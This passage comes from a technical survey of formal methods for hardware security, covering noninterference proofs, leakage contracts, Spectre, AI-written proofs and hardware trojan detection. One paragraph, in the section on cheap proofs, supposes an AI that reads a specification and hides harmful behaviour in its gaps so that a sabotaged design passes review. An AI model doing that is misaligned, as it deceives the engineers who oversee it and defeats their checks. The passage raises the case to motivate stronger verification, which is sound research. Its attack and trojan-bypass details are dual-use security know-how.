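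Engineers could test this access control by writing properties against the attacks they know: a write to protected memory, a forged request to a device, a flood of messages that delays an encryption, and so on. The operation integrity property replaces all of these:

```
for all traces t, t′ of a security-critical operation, and every cycle n:
  if   the trusted blocks are in the same state in t and t′ at cycle n,
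  and  the chip's inputs are the same in t and t′ from cycle n on,
  then the trusted blocks' outputs are the same in t and t′ after cycle n
```

The untrusted blocks can be in different states in the two traces, so the property requires that nothing they do can change what the trusted blocks output. A forged request or even a one-cycle delay violates it. If the proof fails, the counterexample shows the part of the circuit through which an untrusted block affected the output.

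Mehmedagić and colleagues tried the method on Earl Grey, a system-on-chip from the OpenTitan project. OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, the part of a device that stores its keys and checks its software when it starts. They added access control to the connections between the chip's blocks, and added malicious blocks to represent the threat. They used the method to find vulnerabilities during the design work, repaired them, and proved that no untrusted block in the final design can affect the integrity of a security-critical operation. They believe this was the first such proof for the RTL of a realistically sized system-on-chip.

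The proof needs no list of attacks, but people still have to designate one block as the trusted base, which alone controls the access rules. They also have to provide the set of permitted configurations, each of which specifies which blocks are trusted during a particular kind of operation. The property applies only while the chip is in one of these configurations. The proof also assumes that the trusted blocks and the outside world do not intentionally help the untrusted ones.

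These three kinds of list leave different gaps:

| What people list | If they forget an entry |
|---|---|
| Forbidden paths (Jasper's app) | Nobody checks that path |
| Secure storage and permitted paths (Mentor) | A forgotten path causes a false alarm, and nobody checks a forgotten secret |
| Trusted blocks and permitted configurations (Mehmedagić and colleagues) | A forgotten block counts as hostile and may cause a false alarm, and the proof does not cover a forgotten configuration |

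The last list is also easier to complete. Nobody can enumerate every possible attack, but a chip has a limited number of blocks, and its designers have to decide which configurations to permit anyway in order to program the access control. But if a configuration wrongly marks the sabotaged DMA engine as trusted, the proof succeeds even though the engine can change anything.

### Letting AI write the properties

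Language models could take over some of this work, but researchers have mostly used them for other parts of the process. Dai and colleagues note that earlier projects focused on ordinary assertions and tests, and that relatively few have looked at formal proofs about information flow. In their own work, people write the property and the model only helps to prove it, by splitting hard proofs into easier ones. They also mention LLM-IFT, in which the model judges directly from the RTL whether a design leaks, but no formal tool checks its answer.

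There is therefore little evidence on how correct or complete AI-written security properties are. The work by Homs and colleagues on AI-written assertions does not settle the question, because they took the existing design as correct. This is a serious limitation for security, because if a model derives its properties from the RTL of a debug interface that lacks a password, those properties will describe an interface without one, and the formal tool will prove them true. To do better, the model would need to derive its properties from what such interfaces are normally supposed to do. Models were trained on a great deal of text about chip vulnerabilities, so they may be good at this, but somebody would have to measure it, for example by testing them on the 31 PULPissimo bugs in a form they haven't already seen.

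By contrast, AI systems have become very good at writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of 239 of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal properties. Fuzz tests feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established proof-checking program, accepted them. The project took a few weeks. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) reports that Claude wrote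 about a billion lines of Rocq for it.

Each proof shows that for any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running on Linux and a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory.

All of these are properties of single runs, and none of them is about secrecy in the sense of noninterference. A software version of the early-exit PIN check would pass because it never crashes, stays within its own memory, and always exits normally. The proofs do help secrecy indirectly, because attackers often steal data by making a program read memory it shouldn't, and memory safety prevents much of that.

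The fuzz tests also meant that nobody had to write a new specification. "The program should not crash" applies to almost any software, and programmers had already written tests that identified which parts of each library to check. Secrecy has no comparable stock of ready-made tests, because somebody has to specify for each program which inputs are secret and who can see what. In an encryption library, it's usually obvious that the key is secret and should not affect the running time, so proofs of that property could plausibly be the next to scale up. The HardFails bugs suggest that specifying secrecy for a whole chip would take much more work.

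### Does cheap proof solve the problem or move it?

Before most of these results, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He expected the hard part to become the specification, that is, whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. But he argued that this would be a large improvement, because writing a specification is far easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand.

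A year later, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who verify software for a living, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to the specification, the model of the system, and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with these things, so they have an interest in saying so, but other people's experience supports them.

- Symbolic Software (2026) examined a verified implementation of ML-KEM, a method of exchanging keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. It reported two errors in the mathematical specification, and one in a proof that the documentation described as complete. The company is in a public dispute with Cryspen, which wrote the code. If the report is right, a proof against the faulty specification only shows that the code agrees with the mistake.
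- The blog kirancodes.me describes a verified compression library whose main theorem says that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for any input under a gigabyte. An AI agent ran over 105 million fuzz tests on the library and found faults only in parts that no theorem covered. The theorem also leaves a lot open. A "compressor" that never made any file smaller could satisfy it.

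These two cases show different problems, and making proofs easier helps much more with the first. When a property is wrong, trying to prove it often exposes the mistake, because the code and the property don't match. Tolmach and Klaus describe an engineer at Anthropic who had a model formalise one of the company's software tools and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. With AI doing the proofs, engineers can also repeat Dai and colleagues' test, which used a design built to leak, for every property and with hundreds of different leaks.

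No proof fails when a property is missing, so the omission can go unnoticed. Every written property can pass even if the chip keeps its key in unprotected memory. Broad properties such as operation integrity reduce this problem because they forbid every effect that nobody has permitted. Their use was once limited mainly by the effort of proving them, so they should become more common as proofs take less effort. People still have to specify which data is secret and which parts are trusted.

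How much a gap in a specification matters also depends on who produces the design. Human designers make mistakes more or less at random, so most gaps never coincide with a bug. An AI that wanted to get a harmful design accepted could read the specification, find the gaps and put the harmful behavior there. The bugs in PULPissimo were honest errors or imitations of them, so a designer trying to hide bugs could probably get a larger share past the same tools and 54 teams.

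## Permitted leaks and timing contracts

Strict noninterference rules out encryption chips as well as PIN locks, because encrypted text depends on the key. Specifications for useful devices must therefore state which information about a secret may become public, a permission security researchers call declassification.

### Writing the exception into the formula

Let D be the permitted function. It takes the public input p and the secret s and returns exactly the information that may come out. The formula for noninterference then gets one extra condition:

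```
for all p, s, s′:
  if D(p, s) = D(p, s′), then f(p, s) = f(p, s′)
```

As before, f gives what the observer sees. Two runs must look the same to the observer if they agree on the public inputs and on the permitted information, which D returns. The formula is ordinary noninterference if D always returns the same value, and it allows any leak if D returns the whole secret.

For the PIN lock, D is the verdict, which is 1 if the typed PIN equals the stored one and 0 otherwise. Engineers can check the formula with the same pair of copies as before and one added assumption:

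```
assume  (typed == stored_A) == (typed == stored_B)
assert  done_A == done_B  and  ok_A == ok_B
```

Suppose somebody types 4219 into two copies of a checker, one storing 4719 and the other 5719. The guess is wrong in both, so the formula requires the copies to look the same to the observer. Fixed-time checkers do, but early-exit checkers raise "done" in different cycles. If the copies store 4719 and 4219 instead, the verdicts differ and the formula requires nothing. So it accepts the fixed-time checker and rejects the early-exit one, even when the observer can see "ok".

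The formula limits only what information may be released. A policy also has to specify who may cause the release, where the information may appear, and when. Anybody who can reach the keypad chooses the typed PIN, and so chooses which fact about the stored PIN the lock reveals. A design that also sent the verdict to a debug pin would still satisfy the formula. The formula doesn't limit the number of guesses either, so somebody who types all 10,000 PINs learns the stored one without violating it. The designers need another rule, for example that the lock refuses further guesses after three wrong ones, which is an ordinary trace property.

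The line "not through aes_core" in the earlier path check specifies where information may be released. For encryption it is hard to do better, because the formula above fails. Let D be the encrypted text, and suppose the attacker knows the messages. After a few blocks, only one key fits the text, so two runs that agree on D have the same key, and the formula places no further requirement on them. A chip that then printed its key would still satisfy the formula. This is because the formula treats anything that could in principle be computed from released information as already released, even if the computation would take billions of years.

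A permitted release can also take the form of a statement about one run at a time. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, give the example of a program that may leak a username u but not a passphrase s:

```
there is a function g such that, for all u and s:   leakage = g(u)
```

The same g has to work for every passphrase s, so the statement has to introduce g before s. If we could choose g after seeing s, we could choose the function that always returns s, and the passphrase could leak. Fixing g prevents this, as the second run does in the two-run formula.

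### Measuring a leak in bits

In 2009, Geoffrey Smith proposed a way to measure how much a device leaks. It starts from the secret's vulnerability V, the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. The secret's min-entropy is log₂(1/V) bits, and the leak is the amount by which an observation lowers the min-entropy. For a random four-digit PIN, V is 1/10,000 and the min-entropy is 13.3 bits.

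| | Fixed-time checker | Early-exit checker |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes of one guess | 2: right, wrong | 5: right, or wrong in cycle 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Chance of naming the PIN afterwards | 2 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Leak in Smith's measure | 1 bit | 2.3 bits |
| Leak in Shannon's measure | 0.0015 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Guesses needed, at most | 10,000 | 40 |

The second row follows from the first. After each outcome the attacker has one best guess, and each best guess is the stored PIN in one case out of 10,000. The leak is therefore the logarithm of the number of outcomes. A device with this many outcomes can't leak more than that, even when some PINs are more likely than others.

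The fourth row uses Shannon entropy, the usual measure of information, which averages over all outcomes. Smith objects that a secret can have high Shannon entropy and still be easy to guess. Suppose a key is a factory default half the time and otherwise a random 128-bit number. Its Shannon entropy is about 65 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit, because an attacker who tries the default is right half the time.

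Neither measure works well for an attacker who can guess many times. The fixed-time lock's leak of one bit seems close to the early-exit lock's 2.3 bits, yet after 40 guesses the attacker always has the early-exit lock's PIN and has only a 0.4% chance of having the fixed-time lock's PIN. Smith's measure assumes that the attacker gets a single try after the observation.

A specification can limit the leak in bits. A limit of 2 bits per guess allows at most four outcomes. It is violated exactly when five runs with the same typed PIN give five different observations, so engineers can check it with five copies of the circuit. But the limit doesn't restrict which bits leak. A malicious designer could build a lock in which the typed PIN selects a list of PINs, and a wrong guess raises "done" in cycle 2, 3 or 4 depending on which third of that list contains the stored PIN. With the correct verdict,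 that makes four outcomes. The lock meets all three functional assertions and leaks less per guess than the early-exit checker, but nine guesses reveal the PIN, because nine three-way results can distinguish 19,683 cases. The formula with D rejects this design.

### What instruction sets left out

Deciding what may leak is a much larger problem for a processor, because it runs programs its designers have never seen. Programmers rely on the instruction-set architecture (ISA), a specification of what each instruction does to registers and memory. An ISA traditionally does not specify timing, so designers can make processors faster.

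Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, traces awareness of this danger to Butler Lampson, who pointed out in 1973 that a program can pass on information through its effect on a system's performance. In the 1980s, the US government's criteria for secure computers required formal analysis of some covert channels but accepted informal analysis of timing channels, because the technology could not yet support formal analysis of timing. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed how to recover encryption keys by measuring how long operations take.

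The attacks called Spectre and Meltdown, published in 2018, affected nearly every fast processor sold since the mid-1990s. Both exploit instructions that a processor runs ahead of time and later cancels. Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios (2025), in *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution*, explain Spectre with two lines of a victim's program:

```
if (x < array1_size)
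    y = array2[array1[x]];
```

1. The attacker supplies many values of x that are within range. The branch predictor learns to expect that the test succeeds.
2. The attacker supplies an x that is out of range, so that array1[x] refers to a secret byte elsewhere in memory.
3. While the processor is still working out the test, it follows the prediction. It reads the secret byte and uses it as a position in array2, which brings one particular entry of array2 into the cache.
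4. The processor discovers the mistake and cancels both reads. The registers are as the ISA requires, but the entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each entry that the byte could have selected. The fast one gives the secret byte.

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads memory it has no permission to read, and the processor uses the value before the permission check finishes. Walter and colleagues mention rates of about 500 kilobytes per second.

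Every step that changes a register or memory conforms to the ISA, so these processors could have been proved functionally correct. Patches for single attacks did not work for long. When Intel began to clear the main data cache between programs, attackers turned to the small buffers around it, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*.

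### Splitting the work between hardware and software

A leakage contract adds the missing part to the ISA. It specifies, for each instruction, which information may influence what an attacker sees. Running a program one instruction at a time and noting this information gives a contract trace. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, gave the first formal framework for such contracts. In simplified form, a processor satisfies a contract if:

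```
for every program and every two starting states:
  if the contract traces are equal, then the attacker's observations are equal
```

This is the declassification formula again, with the contract trace as D. The most common contract is the constant-time contract, which permits timing to depend on the path the program takes, the memory addresses it uses, and the operands of instructions whose speed varies. Everything else, including the values in memory, must stay hidden.

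The programmer is responsible for keeping secrets out of the contract trace. A PIN check that loops through the digits and stops at the first wrong one fails, because the contract trace includes the outcome of each branch, which depends on the stored PIN, and no processor can fix that. A loop that always runs four times and combines the differences passes. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) states as a theorem that if a program's contract trace does not depend on the secret and the processor satisfies the contract, the program leaks nothing about the secret to the attacker on that processor. Programmers therefore don't need to know how the processor works inside.

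A stronger contract permits fewer leaks and restricts the hardware designer more. Every program would be safe on a processor that satisfied a contract permitting no leaks. Any processor would satisfy a contract permitting every leak, but that contract would guarantee no protection.

Guarnieri and colleagues showed that processors which run instructions ahead of time violate the constant-time contract, because the Spectre program's contract trace doesn't include the cancelled reads. Several proposed defences against Spectre violate it too. They protect data that the processor loads only by mistake, which is enough to confine an untrusted program to its own memory. But some don't protect a secret that the program had already loaded legitimately, so a cancelled instruction can still use it as an address. Cryptographic code routinely handles such secrets, so it still needs extra checks or instructions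 that stop the processor from running ahead.

Manufacturers now offer partial guarantees about timing. Arm and Intel have a mode in which listed instructions take the same time whatever their data, and RISC-V has a similar extension that is always on. Reineke points out that none of these guarantees rules out timing variation caused by speculative execution, and he considers it an open question how to express them precisely as contracts.

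### Finding the contract a processor satisfies

*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) introduced LeaVe, the first tool to prove that RTL code satisfies a contract. The direct approach compares two copies of the real processor with two copies of a simple model that runs one instruction at a time and produces the contract traces. LeaVe drops the simple models and reads the contract trace off the real processor as each instruction finishes. This cut the proof for Sodor, the small two-stage processor that Compass later used, from 33.5 hours to 98 minutes.

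Wang and colleagues then looked for the strongest contract that each processor satisfies, against an attacker who sees when each instruction finishes:

| Processor | What may influence its timing, besides the instructions executed | Proof time |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | nothing | 7 minutes |
| Sodor | branch outcomes | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default version | branch outcomes, whether a divisor is 0, whether memory accesses are aligned | 25 hours |
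| Ibex with a one-line cache | branch outcomes, whether a divisor is 0, memory addresses | 23 hours |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | branch outcomes, whether a divisor is 0, alignment, operands of multiplications | 22 hours |

Each entry in the table corresponds to a feature of the design. Ibex takes one cycle to divide by 0 and 37 to divide by anything else. With the cache, a memory access takes three cycles if the data are cached and four if not, so the access time can reveal information about the address. A programmer can use the table to see where not to use secret data, and an engineer can use it to see what information each design choice leaks.

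LeaVe assumes that the processor is functionally correct and that no interrupts or exceptions occur. It also cannot handle out-of-order processors, but Contract Shadow Logic, by Tan and colleagues, can handle small ones. It uses the same reduction from four machines to two, and extracts the contract trace with extra circuitry that an engineer writes in a few hours. On a small out-of-order core with defences, it completed all the proofs within 45 hours, while the four-machine version finished none in seven days.

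Contract Shadow Logic also found attacks on BOOM, the larger open-source processor, without users having to specify where to look. The first took two hours to find and began with a read from a misaligned address. UPEC, the two-copy method that earlier researchers had applied to BOOM, had missed it because its users had to name the source of the mistaken execution, and they had named only wrongly predicted branches. But Contract Shadow Logic could not prove a repaired BOOM secure, because its proof time grew exponentially with the number of unfinished instructions the processor can track. The small core tracked four, and commercial processors track more than a hundred. Dong and colleagues' later proofs for MegaBOOM got further, but they relied on a defence chosen to suit the proof.

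Reineke, writing in October 2026, still describes contract verification as limited to fairly simple processors. Outsiders also can't examine commercial designs, so researchers test finished chips instead. They run one program on two inputs that have the same contract trace and look for a difference. These tests have uncovered several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, though they cannot prove that none remain.

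### Granite and the multiplier that skips zeros

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, prove correctness and secrecy together, in the Rocq proof assistant instead of a model checker. Their definition compares all the secrets a program might hold. Write P for everything public, including the program:

```
if    for all secrets s, s′ and every number of steps n:
        contract_trace(P, s, n) = contract_trace(P, s′, n)
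then  for all secrets s, s′ and every number of cycles m:
        observations(P, s, m) = observations(P, s′, m)
```

If the contract's trace does not depend on the secrets, neither do the signals an observer sees in each cycle on the wires that connect the processor to outside devices.

Their example component is a multiplier that skips zeros. It takes one cycle if either operand is zero and n cycles otherwise, for some fixed n. The contract therefore lets each multiplication reveal one bit, whether either operand is zero. To show that nothing else affects the timing, the proof must supply a function that takes these bits and the request times and computes when results appear. As in the username example, the function must be the same for all secrets.

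The easiest way to supply it is to run a shadow copy of the multiplier that never receives the real operands. When the revealed bit indicates a zero, the copy multiplies 0 by 0. Otherwise it multiplies two fixed nonzero numbers.

| Multiplication | Revealed bit | Real multiplier | Shadow copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 × 7 | a zero | 1 cycle | 1 cycle |
| 6 × 7 | no zero | n cycles | n cycles |
| 6 × 1 | no zero | n cycles | n cycles |

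The two always finish together, so the shadow copy is the required function. If a designer adds another shortcut, so that multiplying by 1 also takes one cycle, then 6 × 7 and 6 × 1 reveal the same bit but take different times. No function of the bit can return both times, so the proof fails. The specification doesn't fix n, so a designer can replace the multiplier with another that meets the specification and keep the proof of the rest of the processor.

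Lau and colleagues did the same for a whole processor. Its shadow copy has dummy values in place of the secret data and takes branch outcomes and memory addresses from the contract trace. This also solves the refinement problem with interrupts, because the processor may use only public information to decide when to take one.

The finished proof covers a four-stage processor with a subset of RISC-V instructions, branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts and communication with outside devices. Adding the branch predictor took less than a day and required no change to the specification. Lau and colleagues also wrote a program that checks whether compiled code is constant-time, and proved the checker sound. It accepted an existing implementation of the Salsa20 cipher in under a second. The two proofs combine into a theorem about that cipher running on that processor. The contract does not appear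 in this theorem, so a mistake in the contract could not make the theorem false.

The theorem still depends on unproved assumptions. Granite assumes the memory system's behaviour, including that its timing depends only on addresses. A 200-line program that translates the design into SystemVerilog is also unproved. The processor runs one thread at a time and cannot modify its own programs. The model excludes power consumption, timing differences within a clock cycle and attacks that need physical access.

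LeaVe and Contract Shadow Logic need much less human work than Granite, and they apply to processors written by other people. But they leave functional correctness to a separate proof. If an instruction that should clear a register doesn't, the contract trace that programmers reason about no longer matches what the processor does, and the guarantee doesn't hold.

### Letting the functional specification set the limit

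For a device with one fixed job, engineers can avoid listing permitted leaks. They can instead require information-preserving refinement, which means the device reveals nothing beyond what its functional specification returns to the user. Anish Athalye, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich introduced this property in 2022 with Knox, a framework for verifying hardware security modules, which are small devices that guard keys.

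The definition uses a hypothetical emulator that has no access to the secret. The emulator can only call the functional specification, as any user could, and must use the answers to reproduce every signal on the device's wires in every cycle. If it can, the wires carry no more information than the answers.

Suppose a PIN lock's specification is a function check(guess) that returns yes or no and shuts the lock after three wrong guesses. To imitate the fixed-time checker, the emulator calls check once, waits until cycle 4 and raises the right signals. To imitate the early-exit checker, it would have to know which digit was wrong. A "no" doesn't reveal that, and extra calls would use up the remaining guesses. If the specification allowed unlimited calls, the emulator could try all 10,000 PINs and then imitate any leak.

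The approach also works for encryption if the emulator must run in a feasible amount of time. Such an emulator cannot find the key from the encrypted text, so a chip that printed its key would fail.

Parfait, which Athalye and others presented in 2024, proves this property for hardware and software together, but only for a specific program running on PicoRV32, a very small processor. A leakage contract takes more effort to write but protects every program that respects it. Lau and colleagues add that Parfait's approach gives no blueprint for building and verifying the hardware and software as separate components.

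### When the contract is wrong

A contract is an assumption about the processor, and if it is false, a proof that relies on it doesn't show that the software is secure on that processor. HACL*, a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs, assumes that integer multiplication takes constant time. Lau and colleagues point out that this is false on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors. The proofs are still valid there, but an attacker may be able to learn something about a secret by timing the code. OpenSSL, one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries, also shipped code that was secure only under a model that assumed arithmetic timing doesn't vary.

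Alexandra Michael concludes in UW PLSE's *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026) that a proof of security holds only for a stated adversary and environment. Even the set of constant-time instructions differs between architectures, so an unchanged verified program can become insecure when moved to another processor.

A contract can also omit something no one has thought of. Lau and colleagues first tried to verify their processor against the usual constant-time contract, but could not finish the proof because the contract did not list writes to the register that holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives. If a program writes a secret into this register, the secret determines which instructions run next, and so the timing. Earlier work by Conoly and colleagues, which proved software constant-time down to RISC-V machine code, had the same gap.

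People found the omission because they also had to prove something about the hardware. If an AI had supplied software with proofs against the older contract, a checker would have accepted a program that put a secret in this register, and the proofs would have been correct. Such errors are much easier to find when proofs about both the hardware and the software have to use the same contract.

Hardware proofs cannot reveal that a specification omits a leak if the RTL doesn't model that leak. In the fixed-time PIN checker, the bit that records a wrong digit changes from 0 to 1 in the cycle of the first mismatch, and a register usually draws a little more power when its value changes. Someone who measures the chip's power precisely enough can see which digit was wrong and again needs only 40 guesses, even though the two-copy proof that "done" reveals nothing is still valid.

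Engineers can extend contracts to cover such effects if someone first models the effects. Reineke cites work that verified the Ibex processor against a power contract, which specifies what each instruction may reveal through power consumption. A person had to work out by hand how the hardware's registers correspond to the contract's, and the guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the chip's power consumption.

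## Hardware trojan detection

A hardware trojan is malicious logic hidden in a chip design. Its trigger responds to a rare event, such as a particular input, a series of inputs or a counter reaching some value. Its payload then does the harm, for example by leaking a key, corrupting results, giving an ordinary user extra permissions or shutting the chip down. Most trojans don't change the chip's behavior until the trigger fires.

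Companies worry about trojans because they buy much of a modern chip from other firms. Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2017), in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, write that a system-on-chip usually contains tens of blocks, most of which the chip's maker typically buys. Outside firms may also add test circuitry, lay out the design and manufacture it, and any of them could insert a trojan.

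Hardware trojans are still a mostly hypothetical threat. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, noted that nobody had reported one in a real product. Researchers therefore test their detection methods on trojans that other researchers wrote, many from the public collection Trust-Hub. A perfect score on Trust-Hub shows that a method finds published trojans, but it is weaker evidence that the method would find one built by a determined attacker.

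### Why tests and assertions miss them

Suppose the vendor of the fixed-time PIN lock adds a trojan that opens the lock for any PIN after someone types four particular PINs in a row. There are 10¹⁶ possible series of four PINs, so random tests will almost never trigger it. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines a Trust-Hub encryption chip whose trigger is one message out of 2¹²⁸. After 20,000 random tests, even a six-input cell in the trigger circuit had never changed its output.

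The lock's first assertion requires "ok" to be 1 exactly when the typed PIN equals the stored one, so a model checker can search for the trojan's trigger without relying on luck and return it as a counterexample. But it would miss a trojan that sent the stored PIN to a spare output, because the assertions don't mention that output.

Functional verification can in principle find any trojan that changes the RTL's digital behaviour, as Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Security Verification of Hardware*. This requires a complete and correct specification of the whole design, including every peripheral device, and many companies consider the effort prohibitive. Ordinary specifications describe what a chip should do and rarely rule out other behaviour.

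### Comparing with a trusted version

The most direct way to specify "no trojan" is to require that the suspect design behave exactly like a golden model, a trusted version of the same design. Engineers already use equivalence checkers, programs that prove two designs behave the same, to show that a netlist matches its RTL. If an outside firm adds a trojan during synthesis, the check can expose it. Sisejkovic and colleagues point out that where the RTL leaves a value undefined, the netlist can do something malicious and still pass.

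Equivalence checking leaves open whether the RTL itself contains a trojan. There is usually no trusted version to compare it with, since a company that had one would have little reason to buy the block. Hallman, Landoll and colleagues name RISC-V processors as an exception in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance*. The RISC-V instruction set is public, so somebody other than the vendor can write a model to check against. But an ISA model doesn't specify timing, so a processor with a trojan that signals through timing could still match it.

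Engineers also rarely have a trusted chip to use as a golden model for finished chips. When they do, they can compare its power consumption or delays with those of the chip they are testing, but normal manufacturing variation can hide a small trojan. People who buy a processor off the shelf have no golden design and can't see the chip's internals, which rules out existing detection methods, according to *COVERT* (2026).

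Engineers can build the equivalent of a golden model by writing a complete set of properties. Kunz and colleagues call a set complete if any two designs that satisfy it must behave identically. Any extra behaviour then violates some property. In industrial projects, one person could cover about 2,000 lines of RTL a month this way. At that rate, a design the size of Infineon's 130,000-line TriCore processor would take one person more than five years. AI could greatly reduce this work, but people would still have to check that the properties describe what they want.

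### Looking for suspicious code

Some tools look for code that resembles a trojan, such as a counter that switches something on when it reaches a set value. Hallman and colleagues at the verification company OneSpin and The Aerospace Corporation tested such a scan. It raised fewer than 100 false alarms about triggers across all 90 designs, but it missed the trojans in ten of them. It did well on Trust-Hub examples, yet found only one of the nine trojans that Aerospace's engineers had built and inserted into three realistic designs. The triggers it missed count ordinary control events, as many harmless circuits do.

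Hu, Li and colleagues look for cells that rarely change during simulation, then use a formal tool to find inputs that would change them. If a cell belongs to a trojan, those inputs reveal the trigger. They note that only intent strictly separates a trojan from a design flaw that tests rarely reach. *Hardware Trojans detection through automatic properties extraction and formal verification* (2025) extracts properties automatically by analysing the signals that change in each clock cycle.

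Many detectors use machine learning to recognise trojans from labelled examples. Hu, Li and colleagues warn that such detectors may miss a new trojan whose features the examples don't cover. The detector in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) achieved near-perfect scores on the hidden test cases of a contest to find trojans in netlists without a trusted version for comparison. But neither a high score nor a scan that finds nothing proves that a particular design contains no trojan.

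### Properties about one secret

A property can also forbid one particular harm, such as the key reaching a certain output. Checking it requires no golden model and no knowledge of the trigger, because the tool searches for a run in which the harm happens. Nahiyan and colleagues examined the published methods of this kind and found ways to bypass all of them.

Some of these methods compare values, requiring that an output bit never equal a key bit or its opposite. Nahiyan and colleagues tried this on a small circuit where one input is not connected to one of the outputs, and the tool still reported a leak between them. In the form they tested, the property fails for any two signals, because two bits are always either equal or opposite. Comparing longer values makes chance matches rarer, but a model checker can choose the other inputs to produce one.

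Many proofs also cover only a limited number of cycles. A commercial tool easily found one of the Trust-Hub trojans and showed its trigger. Nahiyan and colleagues then delayed the trojan's effect after its trigger for longer than the tool could search, and the tool no longer found it.

Path tools require the user to name the sink. In two of the benchmarks, the trojan moves the key into an internal register and leaks it through the power that the register consumes. Nahiyan and colleagues used Jasper's path verification app to check for leaks from a key bit to every output port, and the app did not detect these trojans. Somebody who knew about the register could have named it as a sink, but a company that buys a block may know only what the block does.

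A design can leak a secret key even when the vendor supplies a security proof with it. One method based on proof-carrying code gives each signal a number for its sensitivity. The key starts with a positive number, and certain operations lower it, so that properly encrypted text ends up at 0. One benchmark trojan scrambles the key bits before sending them out, which also lowers their number to 0, so the output counts as harmless. The proof could still be valid, because the mistake is in the rule for lowering the numbers.

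### A leak through a permitted route

Path checks have a more basic limitation when the secret is supposed to influence the output. A property that allows the key to influence the ciphertext (encrypted text) also allows a trojan to send the key itself out through the ciphertext port. The exception for the encryption block in the debug-port property is too broad in the same way. Gate-level taint tracking cannot distinguish this trojan from normal encryption either, because it marks the port as tainted in both cases.

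The PIN lock has the same problem with "ok". Suppose that, after a certain series of guesses, a trojan makes "ok" show whether the PIN's last digit is even. A path check treats this like any other verdict. The first functional assertion rejects it, because the assertion specifies the value "ok" must have.

For an encryption chip, the equivalent property requires the ciphertext to be the correct encryption of the message. AES is a public standard, so someone can write this property without the vendor's help. The property is in effect a golden model for one output, though it covers only the values on that port, not their timing. Many purchased blocks have no public standard to compare with.

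Nahiyan and colleagues trace where the key goes. They use a program that normally tests for manufacturing faults, such as a wire permanently stuck at 0 or 1, by finding inputs that make the fault visible. They treat one bit of the key as the faulty wire. If the program can make both the stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1 faults visible at a register or output, the key bit influences that register or output. The program works outwards from one layer of registers to the next and lists the places the bit can reach.

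They then apply two rules:

- If the key reaches a register that does not feed the ciphertext port, the register is suspicious, because the encryption doesn't need it.
- If a path from the key to the ciphertext port passes through far fewer gates than the others, the path is suspicious, because real encryption takes many steps.

The method detected all 18 trojans tested. Twelve leaked a key, and six tampered with something, such as the instructions a processor runs. Each check for a leaked key bit took between 1.5 seconds and about six minutes. For most of the AES designs, the key bit reached 42 places, and the rules identified 16 of them as malicious. The trojan with the extra delay took only two seconds longer to find than the original, because the program can set the registers directly instead of simulating the wait.

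The rules are still heuristics, because a leak doesn't have to take a short path. Nahiyan and colleagues argue that synthesis would remove any redundant gates an attacker added to lengthen the path, which is reasonable but not a proof. The fault-testing program can also stop before it finds a path. To detect tampering, somebody has to know what should control each protected register, for example that only the program counter should determine which instruction address the processor uses.

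### Comparing a design with itself

In *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023), Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues present a method that needs neither a golden model nor a named secret. It applies to designs they call "non-interfering", in which the result for each input doesn't depend on earlier or later inputs. (This is a different property from noninterference.) Many accelerators, which are blocks that do one job such as encryption very quickly, work this way. A trojan that waits for a series of events breaks this pattern because its behaviour depends on what happened before.

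The check uses two copies of the design and gives them the same inputs, including the same key. A noninterference proof lets the secrets differ between the copies, whereas here only the histories differ. Each copy starts in its own arbitrary state, which can represent any past, however long:

```
assume  at cycle t:      all inputs match across the copies
prove   at cycle t + 1:  all signals the inputs first reach after 1 cycle match
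        at cycle t + 2:  all signals the inputs first reach after 2 cycles match
        and so on, until the inputs reach nothing new
```

The signals here are registers and outputs. If the design contains a trojan, the solver can choose starting states in which the trojan is active in one copy and dormant in the other. The copies then behave differently, and the counterexample shows where they differ. In effect, the copy with the dormant trojan serves as the golden model.

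Duque Antón and colleagues argue that this detects every trojan whose trigger depends on past events, whatever its payload does. They distinguish three cases:

1. The payload changes at least one register or output that the inputs can affect. The property covers that signal, so the solver can find two starting states from which it differs.
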